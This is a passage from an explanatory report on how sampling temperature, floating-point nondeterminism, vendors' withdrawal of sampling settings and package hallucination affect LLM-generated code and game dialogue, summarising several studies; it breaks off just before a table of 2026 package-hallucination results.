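In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how such probabilities change with temperature. They used four open-weight models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B) and three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with unit tests, and the others contained mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about what one character thinks another believes. For each model and question, they tested 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, usually generating 1,500 answers at each one. Hard tasks need samples this large because a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries will produce about three correct answers in 1,500 samples, but almost always none in ten.

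Nearly every curve of success against temperature had a single peak, and there were two basic shapes. Greedy decoding always gives the same output, so the probability of success at temperature zero is either 1 or 0. A curve that starts at 1 falls from there, while one that starts at 0 rises to a peak and then falls as the output turns to noise. The invented ApplyDamage call in the previous section would produce the second shape. Many easy questions peaked at a temperature just above zero, because a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong first choice.

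Orly and colleagues define the hardness of a question as

H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

where P is the probability of success per try at the best temperature. H is the number of tries that gives about a 63% chance of at least one success. It is about 9.5 for a question with P = 0.1 and about 100 for one with P = 0.01. The average best temperature changed with hardness. Harder questions also had a narrower band of workable temperatures, meaning those with at least half the peak success rate. But the band shrank only with the logarithm of hardness, so even hard questions often had workable temperatures in common.

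The researchers calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures for each number of candidates. It beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of candidates. Using a single temperature but tuning it to the number of candidates recovered much of that gain. Spreading the candidates evenly over the whole temperature range did only somewhat worse than a well-tuned single temperature, so it is a reasonable choice for a team that cannot run its own tuning experiment.

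### Why mixing temperatures adds little

Part of the explanation is that splitting the candidates leaves fewer useful tries for each task. Suppose two tasks peak at different temperatures, each with a success probability of P_E, and a temperature in between solves both with probability P_C. For simplicity, assume that neither peak temperature ever solves the other task. With K candidates per task, the chances of success are

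split between the two peaks: 1 − (1 − P_E)^(K/2)

all at the compromise: 1 − (1 − P_C)^K

When the probabilities are small, splitting does better than a compromise temperature only if P_E is more than twice P_C. For example, with ten candidates and P_E = 10%, splitting succeeds 41% of the time. A compromise temperature succeeds 46% of the time if P_C = 6%, and 34% if P_C = 4%.

The number of candidates also determines the tasks for which the choice of temperature matters. With ten candidates, a model will solve very easy tasks at almost any sensible temperature and fail very hard ones at all of them. Orly and colleagues show that an extra try helps most on a task whose hardness equals the number of candidates. The benefit falls to about 37% of its maximum for tasks three times easier or six times harder. With ten candidates, temperature therefore matters mainly for tasks that the model solves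 between about 2% and 27% of the time. These tasks are similar in hardness and tend to share workable temperatures, so one well-chosen temperature suits most of them.

A studio can tune the temperature to the number of candidates it can check, using a set of trial tasks that only roughly resembles its real work. Orly and colleagues tested this by changing the proportions of easy and hard questions in the tuning set. After moderate changes, 99% of the resulting temperatures lost less than 10% of performance on the original questions.

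This advice depends on having a reliable way to check which candidates are right. In the two-task example, 65% of all candidates are wrong at the higher temperature and 55% at the lower one. A developer who cannot tell which are right is better off with the lower temperature, however many candidates the model generates.

The experiments also don't show where the peaks are for current commercial models, because the largest model tested has about 20 billion parameters and the questions are short. *PerfArena* (2026) reports that several vendors' interfaces ignore the temperature setting or accept only the default for reasoning models, so researchers often have to use open-weight models for this work. The arithmetic of splitting applies to any model, but researchers have to measure the curves for each one.

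In *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection*, Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025) asked GPT-4 to repair each of 20 short Python programs three times at each of three temperatures. The repairs passed the tests in 42 of 60 runs at temperature 0, 40 at 0.5 and 37 at 1. With so few runs, a difference of five could easily be chance. Results for individual programs also moved in opposite directions as the temperature rose. GPT-4 repaired a bucket sort in one of three runs at temperature 0 and in all three at temperature 1, while it always repaired breadth-first search at temperature 0 but mostly failed at temperature 1. The average is therefore a poor guide to which temperature suits a particular program.

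### Different text or a different algorithm

Developers may also want the correct candidates to differ from one another. Suppose a script guides enemies to the player through a maze. One candidate searches for a path separately for each enemy. A second only changes the variable names, and a third only replaces a recursive function with a loop. A fourth calculates every square's distance from the player once and lets all the enemies use the result. The fourth is a real alternative because it may run much faster with hundreds of enemies. The second and third offer almost no choice, even if their text looks quite different.

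Text similarity is a poor measure of this. Er and colleagues used Levenshtein similarity, which is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, relative to the length of the longer one. A score of 1 means the texts are identical. For a function that converts numbers between bases, the average was 0.65 at all three temperatures. They class this as low similarity, yet all nine repairs passed the tests. The scores are also hard to interpret because the paper describes them inconsistently, first as comparing the repairs with each other and elsewhere as comparing them with the correct program.

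Coding style seems to depend on the model and the prompt much more than on temperature. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Signatures of Code*, generated 352,000 Python programs for 22 machine-learning tasks, using Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. They trained a classifier to tell two sets of programs apart by how often common words and identifiers appeared in each program. Its accuracy at telling temperatures apart was about 50% for Grok, no better than guessing, and below 65% for Claude, even between 0.3 and 1. The classifier easily told different models apart. When the researchers asked Claude to minimize printed messages, the classifier distinguished the new programs from the old ones with 100% accuracy.

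The experiment is useful because it varied temperature on large commercial models. But word counts detect a change in typical style better than they detect a wider spread around the same style. Outputs from two temperatures could be almost indistinguishable with this classifier even if one temperature produced more varied algorithms.

### Asking for several distinct solutions

Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, measured the variety of algorithms in generated code. They gave 24 models 1,000 programming-contest problems and generated 50 C++ solutions to each. They kept only the solutions that passed the tests and compared them with correct solutions from human contestants.

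To judge whether two programs were really different, they trained a small model on the verdicts of several commercial language models. Those models had classed pairs of programs as identical, variations, distinct or very distinct. A recursive and a loop-based version of one method count as variations. A brute-force search and a faster method count as distinct. Jangra and Muresan then summarised the similarities within each set of solutions as a Vendi score, an estimate of how many different items the set contains:

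Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, scaled to sum to 1. Twenty identical programs score 1, and twenty programs with nothing in common score 20. Two groups of ten identical programs, with no similarity between the groups, score 2.

The human solutions had an average score of 14.27. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score of any model under ordinary sampling, 4.84. When the numbers of human and model solutions were equal, it reached about 31% of the human score. The human solutions had the advantage of coming from many different people, but combining the output of all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69. The models tended to use the approaches that were most popular among human programmers, so adding more models brought in relatively few new algorithms.

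The researchers then tried two other ways of generating solutions with three open-weight models. The first, verbalized sampling, asked for five different solutions in each prompt. The second showed the model its earlier solutions and required one with a fundamentally different approach. The table shows the results for the strongest and weakest models. Each score uses no more model solutions than there were human solutions to the same problem.

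| Method | Gemma 4 31B: Vendi score | Gemma 4 31B: correct | Phi-4: Vendi score | Phi-4: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 3.42 | 77% | 1.85 | 34% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 4.14 | 77% | 3.22 | 31% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 4.58 | 76% | 3.73 | 28% |
| Five solutions in one answer | 7.45 | 73% | 3.60 | 23% |
| Repeated requests for a different approach | 8.83 | 74% | 4.16 | 24% |

For Gemma, changing the prompt added far more variety than raising the temperature and lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. For the weaker Phi-4, asking for five solutions at once produced slightly less variety and fewer correct programs than a temperature of 1.2. A model that struggles to find one correct method cannot produce five just because the prompt asks for them. With 25 solutions each, Gemma's best result was only about 70% of the human score.

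Naming the desired approach in the prompt also helped, but when a model did not normally use that approach, the share of solutions matching it rose only from 15% to 35%. A developer who wants the distance-map version of the maze script should therefore ask for it by name and check that the code uses it.

The Vendi scores are approximate because the similarity model is imperfect. When given one pair of programs that a panel of six commercial models had labelled similar and another pair labelled different, it ranked the two pairs correctly about 73% of the time. People also find similarity hard to judge, and Jangra and Muresan cite an annotation study in which agreement between human judges fell sharply when the programs differed by more than 500 characters. The large gap between Gemma's results for temperature and for repeated requests is therefore more reliable than a difference of a few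 tenths between scores.

Scores like these are harder to apply to game content. Jangra and Muresan could discard incorrect programs before measuring variety because every problem came with tests, but dialogue has no equivalent test. If four out of ten lines are out of character, they may well raise the diversity score because they differ from the other six. A designer would have to reject the unsuitable lines before measuring the variety of the rest. None of these experiments did this for quests, dialogue or levels, so they cannot show which temperature gives designers the most usable ideas.

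### When a higher temperature reduces variety

The same distinction between variety and usable variety explains why raising the temperature can backfire. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) distinguishes precision, the share of a model's output that is acceptable, from recall, the share of all acceptable outputs that the model covers. A model that always writes the same good line has high precision and low recall. Random text has low precision and low recall, even though it scores well on measures that reward unpredictability, such as entropy.

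Lowering the temperature usually improves precision. Verine and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, recall falls once the temperature passes a certain point, often after rising at first. In most contexts, only a small fraction of the vocabulary is acceptable, but the softmax gives every token some probability. As the temperature rises, the combined probability of the many unacceptable tokens grows, and eventually even rare acceptable tokens lose probability.

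The arrow script from the first section shows the effect. If all three method names now exist in the project and the 50,000 unsuitable tokens remain, the chance of drawing ReduceHealth, the rarest acceptable name, is 0.2% at T = 0.5 and 3.4% at T = 1. At T = 2 it drops to 0.5%, because the unsuitable tokens then hold nearly all the probability. A developer hoping to see this unusual option more often would therefore be worse off raising the temperature from 1 to 2.

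Truncation rules such as min-p reduce this problem by removing the tail. However, they can't add options to which the model assigns very low probability, and a strict cutoff may remove rare but acceptable ones. Verine and colleagues therefore propose training models for greater coverage, then lowering the temperature when precision matters. This training improved recall in most of their experiments. Developers who use a finished commercial model can't train it this way, so the prompting methods in DivAlgo are more practical for them.

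### Raising the temperature only where errors are unlikely

A single temperature applies to every token, although only some tokens can vary safely. In a script, the wording of a comment can change freely, but a different method name may break the program. *Control the Temperature* proposes selective sampling, which switches between greedy decoding and high-temperature sampling token by token.

The method relies on an estimate of sampling risk:

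risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

Here x is the text so far, and R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from x leads to a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result when the model samples one token, v, and then continues greedily. Suppose greedy decoding solves a shopping problem correctly by writing that a pair of shoes costs 20 dollars. If the model has a 0.3 probability of sampling 30 instead, and that leads to a wrong answer, the risk at this token is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The risk is zero at a token where every likely choice leads to the right answer.

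Measuring the risk directly requires finishing the answer many times, so the researchers did this only for training examples. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal activations. During generation, the model uses greedy decoding where the classifier predicts a high risk, and samples elsewhere.

They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of mathematics problems, generating 25 answers to each problem. It performed much like min-p at temperatures up to 0.5 and gave a better combination of accuracy and variety at higher temperatures. They measured variety as the share of distinct word sequences among the correct answers, so it captured differences in wording rather than in how the problems were solved.

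The main experiments did not include code. Method names and arguments seem likely to be high-risk, but the classifier would need training on programs with reliable tests. The classifier would also have a blind spot, because the researchers trained it only on problems that greedy decoding had solved. Selective sampling protects correct first choices but does not repair wrong ones. It also needs access to the model's activations, which commercial interfaces generally do not provide.

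### At least one success or success every time

Most of the experiments on temperature measure whether at least one candidate is correct. A game that generates content during play needs every result to be sound, which changes the choice of temperature. In the two-task example, the higher temperature is much better at producing at least one success in ten tries. But the chance that three runs all succeed, averaged over the two tasks, is 36% at the low temperature and 11% at the higher one. For ten runs, it is 17% and 0.3%.

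The first section introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, an estimate that parallels the one for pass@k is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k is the chance that k runs picked at random from a total of n all succeeded. It is zero if fewer than k runs succeeded. With five runs and four successes, pass^2 is 60% and pass^5 is zero. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, runs every task five times and reports pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five runs.

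The difference can be large even for strong agents. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks that involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and reorganising code.

| Agent | Average success per run | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
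| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |

GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs on 29.2% of tasks. If it had the same 43.5% chance of success on every task, that figure would be only about 8%. Its successes were concentrated in the tasks it solved every time, which accounted for about two thirds of its successful runs. Sonnet 4.6 came within about three percentage points of Opus 4.6 on average but was much less consistent.

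Some of the inconsistency may come from the grading. Raghavendra and colleagues combined automatic tests with checklists marked by a language model, and failing any required item meant failure. The study shows how much consistency differs between agents, but because it did not vary the temperature, it does not show how much of the variation comes from sampling.

Reliability figures can also be wrong because of what researchers count as an attempt. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, warn against treating the unit tests on one program as if they were separate programs. Suppose one program passes 4 of its 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Both are faulty and pass only 40% of their tests, but entering the tests into the pass@5 formula as attempts gives scores of 98% and 100%. In a small trial on real software faults, Claude Code's changes passed an average of 80% of the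 tests but fully solved only one task out of five. Similarly, a game script could handle four situations correctly and still be faulty because it crashes in a fifth.

Jiang and colleagues propose reliability@k, which counts complete runs. This corrects the counting error, but despite its name, the measure still gives the probability of at least one success in k runs, not the probability that an agent will succeed every time. Someone choosing a model for run-time generation needs pass^k or the success rate per run.

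Consistency alone is also no evidence of quality. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve qualities of software beyond its basic function, one agent based on GPT-4.1 scored zero in all five runs. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that repeatedly fail in the same way without any sign of trouble. Developers therefore have to check repeated results against the requirements as well as against each other.

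## Repeated runs and the sampling settings that vendors still offer

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at this setting as "mostly deterministic", and Anthropic tells developers that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its models.

### How identical requests diverge

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format whose values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add the same three numbers in two orders:

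(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

When the small numbers are added first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half a step, so the total rounds up. When 1 is added earlier, each small number is rounded away because it is less than half a step. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same result in both orders here, but other sums can still differ in the last digit.

A graphics processor (GPU) computes one logit by adding up thousands of products. It divides the work among many processing units and then combines their partial sums. How it divides the work can depend on how many requests it is handling at once. Servers group requests into batches to use the hardware efficiently, and batch size varies with traffic. Other customers' requests can therefore change the order in which the GPU adds the products for a request from a developer's script.

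The resulting error is tiny and usually makes no difference, because the most probable token is far ahead of the others. It can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one question in which the model had to choose between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. Each run then continued from a different text, and the two answers diverged. If TakeDamage and ApplyDamage were this close in the arrow script, two runs at temperature zero could call different methods, and only one of the scripts might compile.

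In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. They then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the GPU adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 texts were identical. This method is slower because the GPU can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 sequences took 42 seconds instead of 26. It only removes the effect of batch size, so a different type of GPU may still produce a different text.

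Higher precision is another remedy. Yuan and colleagues built a system that stores a model's weights in 16 bits but does all arithmetic in FP32, which avoids doubling the memory needed for the weights. A studio can apply these remedies only to a model it runs on its own machines, not to one it rents through a vendor's interface.

With a fixed random seed, the software normally draws tokens using the same sequence of random numbers in every run. In the arrow script at T = 1, a random number below about 0.705 selects TakeDamage and one just above it selects ApplyDamage, so the same seed normally gives the same name. But if the number is very close to 0.705 and rounding moves the boundary past it, the same seed selects a different method. Yuan and colleagues point out that a change in the order of computation can also alter the sequence of random numbers itself. At temperature zero there is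 no draw, so the seed has no effect on the choice of token.

### How much the output varies

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the hardware, batch size and number format. They ran four open-weight models at temperature zero on twelve setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across the twelve setups on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench.

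| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 1.67 | 0.37 | 5,508 | 263 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 2.31 | 0.29 | 4,733 | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.25 | 31 | 0.5 |

The share of solved problems changed little, but the length of the reasoning models' answers varied by thousands of tokens. These models write long chains of reasoning, and their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, so rounding can change which token they choose at many points. Individual answers can therefore differ greatly even when the average score is fairly stable.

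On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The set has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. A studio that compares two models with one run each on 30 trial tasks could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference in quality. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars, or FP32 for anyone who must rely on a single greedy run.

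Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared the probabilities of individual tokens across repeated runs. They ran four models, each small enough for one processor, on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip. Each batch contained one test question and 1 to 15 unrelated questions, and they compared probabilities up to the point where any two runs diverged. In all four models, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed.

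The softmax explains much of this pattern. At T = 1, a small change ε in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)ε. That is 0.25ε for a token at 50% but only about 0.01ε for one at 99%. The change therefore barely affects a closing bracket that the grammar requires, but it can affect a method name that has several plausible alternatives. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to estimate the risk of such changes from the token probabilities of a single run.

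In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent ordinary prompts, such as a request for gardening advice, 20 or 30 times each. The models were gpt-4o-mini, accessed through OpenAI's interface, and Llama 3.1 8B, run on a local GPU. The table shows the number of different answers as a share of all runs.

| Model | Temperature | Same prompt | Slightly reworded prompt |
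|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 24% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 9% | 27% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 99% | 100% |

These percentages are the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, so 30 identical answers would score 3%, and a score of 24% means about seven distinct answers in 30 runs. Nicholson describes 24% as a different output about a quarter of the time, but the chance that two runs differ depends on how often each answer occurs. With seven distinct answers, that chance is 37% if one appears 24 times and the others once each, but 89% if all seven are about equally common. Most differences were probably small, since gpt-4o-mini's answers at temperature zero had an average word overlap of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

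The Llama model handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, so changing batch sizes cannot explain why its answers varied. Both models are old and small, and the percentages will not apply to current ones. The effect of rewording matters more for games, because two players rarely type the same sentence and even a reproducible model could answer them differently.

### Which models still accept sampling settings

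During 2026, Anthropic and Google stopped letting developers set temperature, top-p and top-k on their new models. The dates for Claude come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and migration guides, including the *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Result of changing temperature, top-p or top-k |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Error |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Error |
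| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Error |
| July | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No effect |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Error |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Error |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Possible error |

The release note for Opus 4.7 mentioned only "API breaking changes", and developers had to open the migration guide for details. On 20 August, Anthropic also removed the three parameters from the main methods of its Python library. The announcement of its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, doesn't mention sampling, but Anthropic's rule covers "Claude Opus 4.7 or later models", which should include Fable 5.2. Some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept the settings.

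Google phased out the settings gradually. Users in *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported that the company discouraged changing them on Gemini 3.5 Flash but that the interface still accepted them. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google began to ignore them and announced that future generations would return an error. Gemini 4 Carbon, generally available since 10 November, is part of one of those later generations. Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* teaches developers to tune it with thinking_level, Google's effort setting.

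OpenAI restricted the settings earlier. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, accepted temperature and top-p only when the developer set the reasoning effort to "none", and returned an error at every other level. The rule can change between models, so a team should send a test request to the exact model and effort level it plans to use.

An ignored setting can be harder to notice than an error. The coding program Cursor stopped working with Opus 4.7 on Amazon's Bedrock service because it still sent a temperature setting, as its staff confirmed in the thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. OpenRouter (2026), a service that forwards requests to many vendors, instead removes the sampling parameters from requests to the same model and forwards the rest. A developer who sets the temperature to 0.2 there gets an ordinary answer and may believe that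 the setting worked. Until 22 June, OpenRouter also ignored its own effort setting on Claude models.

The settings remain available for open-weight models because whoever runs the model also runs the sampling software. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide for JavaScript developers, shows how to pass them to Ollama, a program that runs such models locally. Running a model locally also lets a studio fix the GPU, the number format and the batch size.

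### Reasons and objections

Neither company's migration instructions explain why it dropped the settings. Anthropic recommends guiding the model with prompts instead. Google advises writing explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that a developer sends with each request, to make output more deterministic. Google came closest to giving a technical reason when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. It advised developers to leave the temperature at 1 because it had optimised the model's reasoning for that value, and warned that lower settings could cause repetition or worse answers. Other vendors may have similar reasons.

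Fixed settings also help with watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in the choice of words. On 3 November, Anthropic said that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry its watermark if the developer had changed the sampling parameters. This may be one reason for the withdrawal, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

Many developers objected to Google's change. In *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a paying Gemini customer argues that game developers need adjustable randomness for characters who sound natural but not erratic. The customer also complains that programmers lose reproducible code, researchers can no longer repeat experiments at a stated temperature, and Google gave too little notice. Another participant disagrees that better prompts can do the same job and reports moving work to the Chinese model GLM 5.2. Google was not the only vendor to make the change, and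 the post's comparison table wrongly lists Claude Opus 4.8 as offering full control over sampling.

The complaint about reproducible code is overstated, since temperature zero never guaranteed identical output. But Nicholson's table shows that it made repetition much more likely, and developers have lost that. The argument about researchers is stronger, because the change pushes temperature experiments further towards open-weight models. The case for character dialogue is plausible but untested, since Jangra and Muresan were studying program code when they found that prompts can add more variety than temperature.

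The short notice also caused practical trouble. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer lists the sampling parameters among three things that break when a team changes only the model name in its code.

### Effort and instructions

The main control that vendors now offer is the effort setting, which determines how much reasoning a model does before it answers and so affects quality, cost and delay. On Claude Opus 5 the levels run from low to max, and Anthropic warns that max can lead to overthinking on simple tasks.

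More reasoning effort may make a method name more likely to be right, but it doesn't make the text repeatable. Longer reasoning may even make it less repeatable, because rounding can change a token at more points. If rounding changed one token in 10,000 on average, a 500-token answer would come out unchanged about 95% of the time, but one with 10,000 tokens of reasoning only about 37% of the time. Lowering the effort level also doesn't make dialogue more or less adventurous the way temperature does.

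Effort levels also change meaning between model versions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the default fell from high to medium, and that the new model tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. A studio that relied on the default would therefore get different behaviour after an upgrade, and one that had chosen a level would have to test that choice again.

Prompt instructions can replace part of what temperature did. A developer can ask for variety, or tell the model to call TakeDamage and nothing else. Instructions can also change which token ranks first, which no temperature setting can do. The game can choose the variation itself by picking a mood and a topic from lists and inserting them in the prompt. If it saves the seed for its own random numbers, it can pick the same mood and topic again, although the model may still word the line differently.

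Developers cannot use instructions to adjust variability by a precise amount, such as making a character 10% less predictable, and each rewording may change other aspects of the answer. Google and Anthropic have also stopped accepting prefill, in which a developer writes the beginning of the answer and the model continues it, on their new models. Developers used prefill to enforce a format or keep a character's voice consistent.

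### Output schemas

To control format, the vendors suggest structured outputs. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must contain and their types. Software can enforce the schema during generation by excluding every token that would break the format, much as top-k excludes unlikely ones. A schema can ensure that a quiz question has four options and a number marking one as correct, so that the game can read it, but it can't ensure that the marked option is the right answer.

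A schema can also prevent some hallucinations. For classification tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* recommends fields that accept only listed values. If a game used such a field for the places on its map, the model could not send the player to a village that doesn't exist, although it might still pick the wrong place from the list. The field would not restrict free text elsewhere in the answer, so a line of dialogue could still mention a nonexistent village.

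### Pinned versions and stored outputs

Pinning a version means requesting a model by an identifier that the vendor won't reassign to a newer model. Anthropic describes claude-haiku-5-5 as such an identifier. Pinning prevents an unannounced switch to a model that behaves differently, so prompts and validators that a team has tested should keep working about as well. The batch size and hardware can still change, so answers can still vary between runs.

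It also lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the model running. Claude Opus 4.1 had an identifier dated 5 August 2025. Anthropic retired the model exactly a year later, with two months' notice, and requests to it now return an error. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives 16 April 2027, a year after launch, as the earliest date that model may be removed from Bedrock. Players may keep a game for much longer than a year.

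In September, Google (2026) restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who were already using them. According to a summary in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google's notice of 1 December announced the deprecation of Gemini 4 Argon and automatic routing for Argon and Gemini 2.5. If a vendor forwards requests for an old model to a newer one, a game keeps running, but its dialogue may change even though its code has not. Teams can catch such changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of test prompts and recording which model answered. A studio that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it after the vendor retires it, but has to maintain the hardware and software to run it.

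Only stored output repeats exactly. Programmers routinely save a generated script with the rest of the project instead of generating it again for each build. A studio can do the same with dialogue. It might generate 500 lines, have writers approve 200, and ship those with the game, which then picks among them at random. Players still get variety, and writers have reviewed every line. If the seed for the random selection is saved, testers can replay the same sequence.

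Storage is harder with run-time generation because the software can't store an answer before the player asks the question, but it can save each answer afterwards. A character's promise then stays the same when the player reloads the game, and a developer who receives a bug report can see the exact text that caused the problem. Saving the prompt, the model identifier and the effort setting as well helps the developer find out why the model produced that text. The game can reuse an answer for another player only if it can match equivalent questions. A lookup by exact wording would miss most rephrasings, and a looser match might return an answer to a different question.

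## Measurements of invented packages and library functions

Invented packages are easier to count than other invented code, because public registries list the packages that exist. A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers install by name. Python packages come mainly from the registry PyPI, JavaScript packages from npm, and Rust packages, known as crates, from crates.io.

### From prompt to hallucination rate

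Researchers send a model a fixed set of programming requests, extract the package names from its answers and look up each name in the registry. A name that isn't there counts as a package hallucination.

Package names are hard to extract from code because an import statement names a module, a unit of code inside a package, and the two names can differ. For example, the command "pip install pyyaml" installs the package that "import yaml" loads, so a checker that looks for a package called "yaml" may flag correct code. In *We Have a Package for You!*, the study that most later work builds on, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) therefore avoided import statements and took names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the original task called for.

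Another error is to count modules that come with the language as inventions. Python's "os" and "math" are not in package registries because every Python installation already has them. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight small open-weight models. Under ordinary sampling, 24.7% of the Python packages the models named were invented. Counting built-in modules as inventions would have raised that to 32.3%.

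The hallucination rate also depends on what is counted. Suppose one answer lists ten packages, six of them invented, and another lists a single real one. The rate is 55% across all packages, 30% if the two answers' rates are averaged, and 50% if it is the share of answers with at least one invented package. In Djire and colleagues' data, the smallest Qwen model invented 63.1% of the Rust packages it named, but its average rate per request was 39.8%, because its longer lists tended to contain a higher share of invented packages. The wording of the request can lengthen the list. One template in *Importing Phantoms* (2025) asks for five libraries that do a given job, so a model that can name only two real ones may invent the other three.

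The date of the registry list also affects the measured rate. If the list is older than the answers, new packages look invented. If it is newer, an invented name may look real because someone has since registered it. Spracklen and colleagues used lists from 10 January 2024 and describe their rates as a lower bound, since attackers might already have registered some of the invented names.

### The 2024 baseline

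Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 open ones such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. Half the requests were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples and named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist.

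The commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The rate was higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%). Few of the invented names were simple misspellings. Of the invented Python names, 13% were within two characters of a real package name, while almost half differed from every real name by at least six characters. About 9% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

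To find out how often invented names recurred, the researchers took 500 prompts that had each produced one and sent every prompt ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. These figures cover only prompts that had already produced an invented name, so they don't measure how often an ordinary prompt would produce one.

Raising the temperature increased the rate of invented packages in this study, mostly at high values. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, the rate rose slightly between 0 and 1, then climbed to 31.8% and 8.9% respectively at a temperature of 2. Two open models, which accepted temperatures up to 5, invented more packages than they named correctly at high enough temperatures. Stricter top-p, top-k and min-p settings raised the rate by about 1% on average. This fits the earlier explanation that discarding unlikely tokens cannot remove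 a wrong name that the model ranks first.

Greedy decoding has mixed effects for the same reason. In Djire and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average rate from 29.7% to 25.6% but raised the smallest DeepSeek model's rate on Rust from 49.1% to 70.7%. For two of the eight models, the greedy and sampled rates are identical to the decimal in all four languages tested. That is very unlikely with real sampling, so the decoding setting may not have taken effect for those models.

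### Five models in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov sent the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers, one per prompt and model (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Version 4 of the study, from November, replaces all the figures in earlier versions. The table's last column leaves out answers without usable code and is calculated from the two columns before it.

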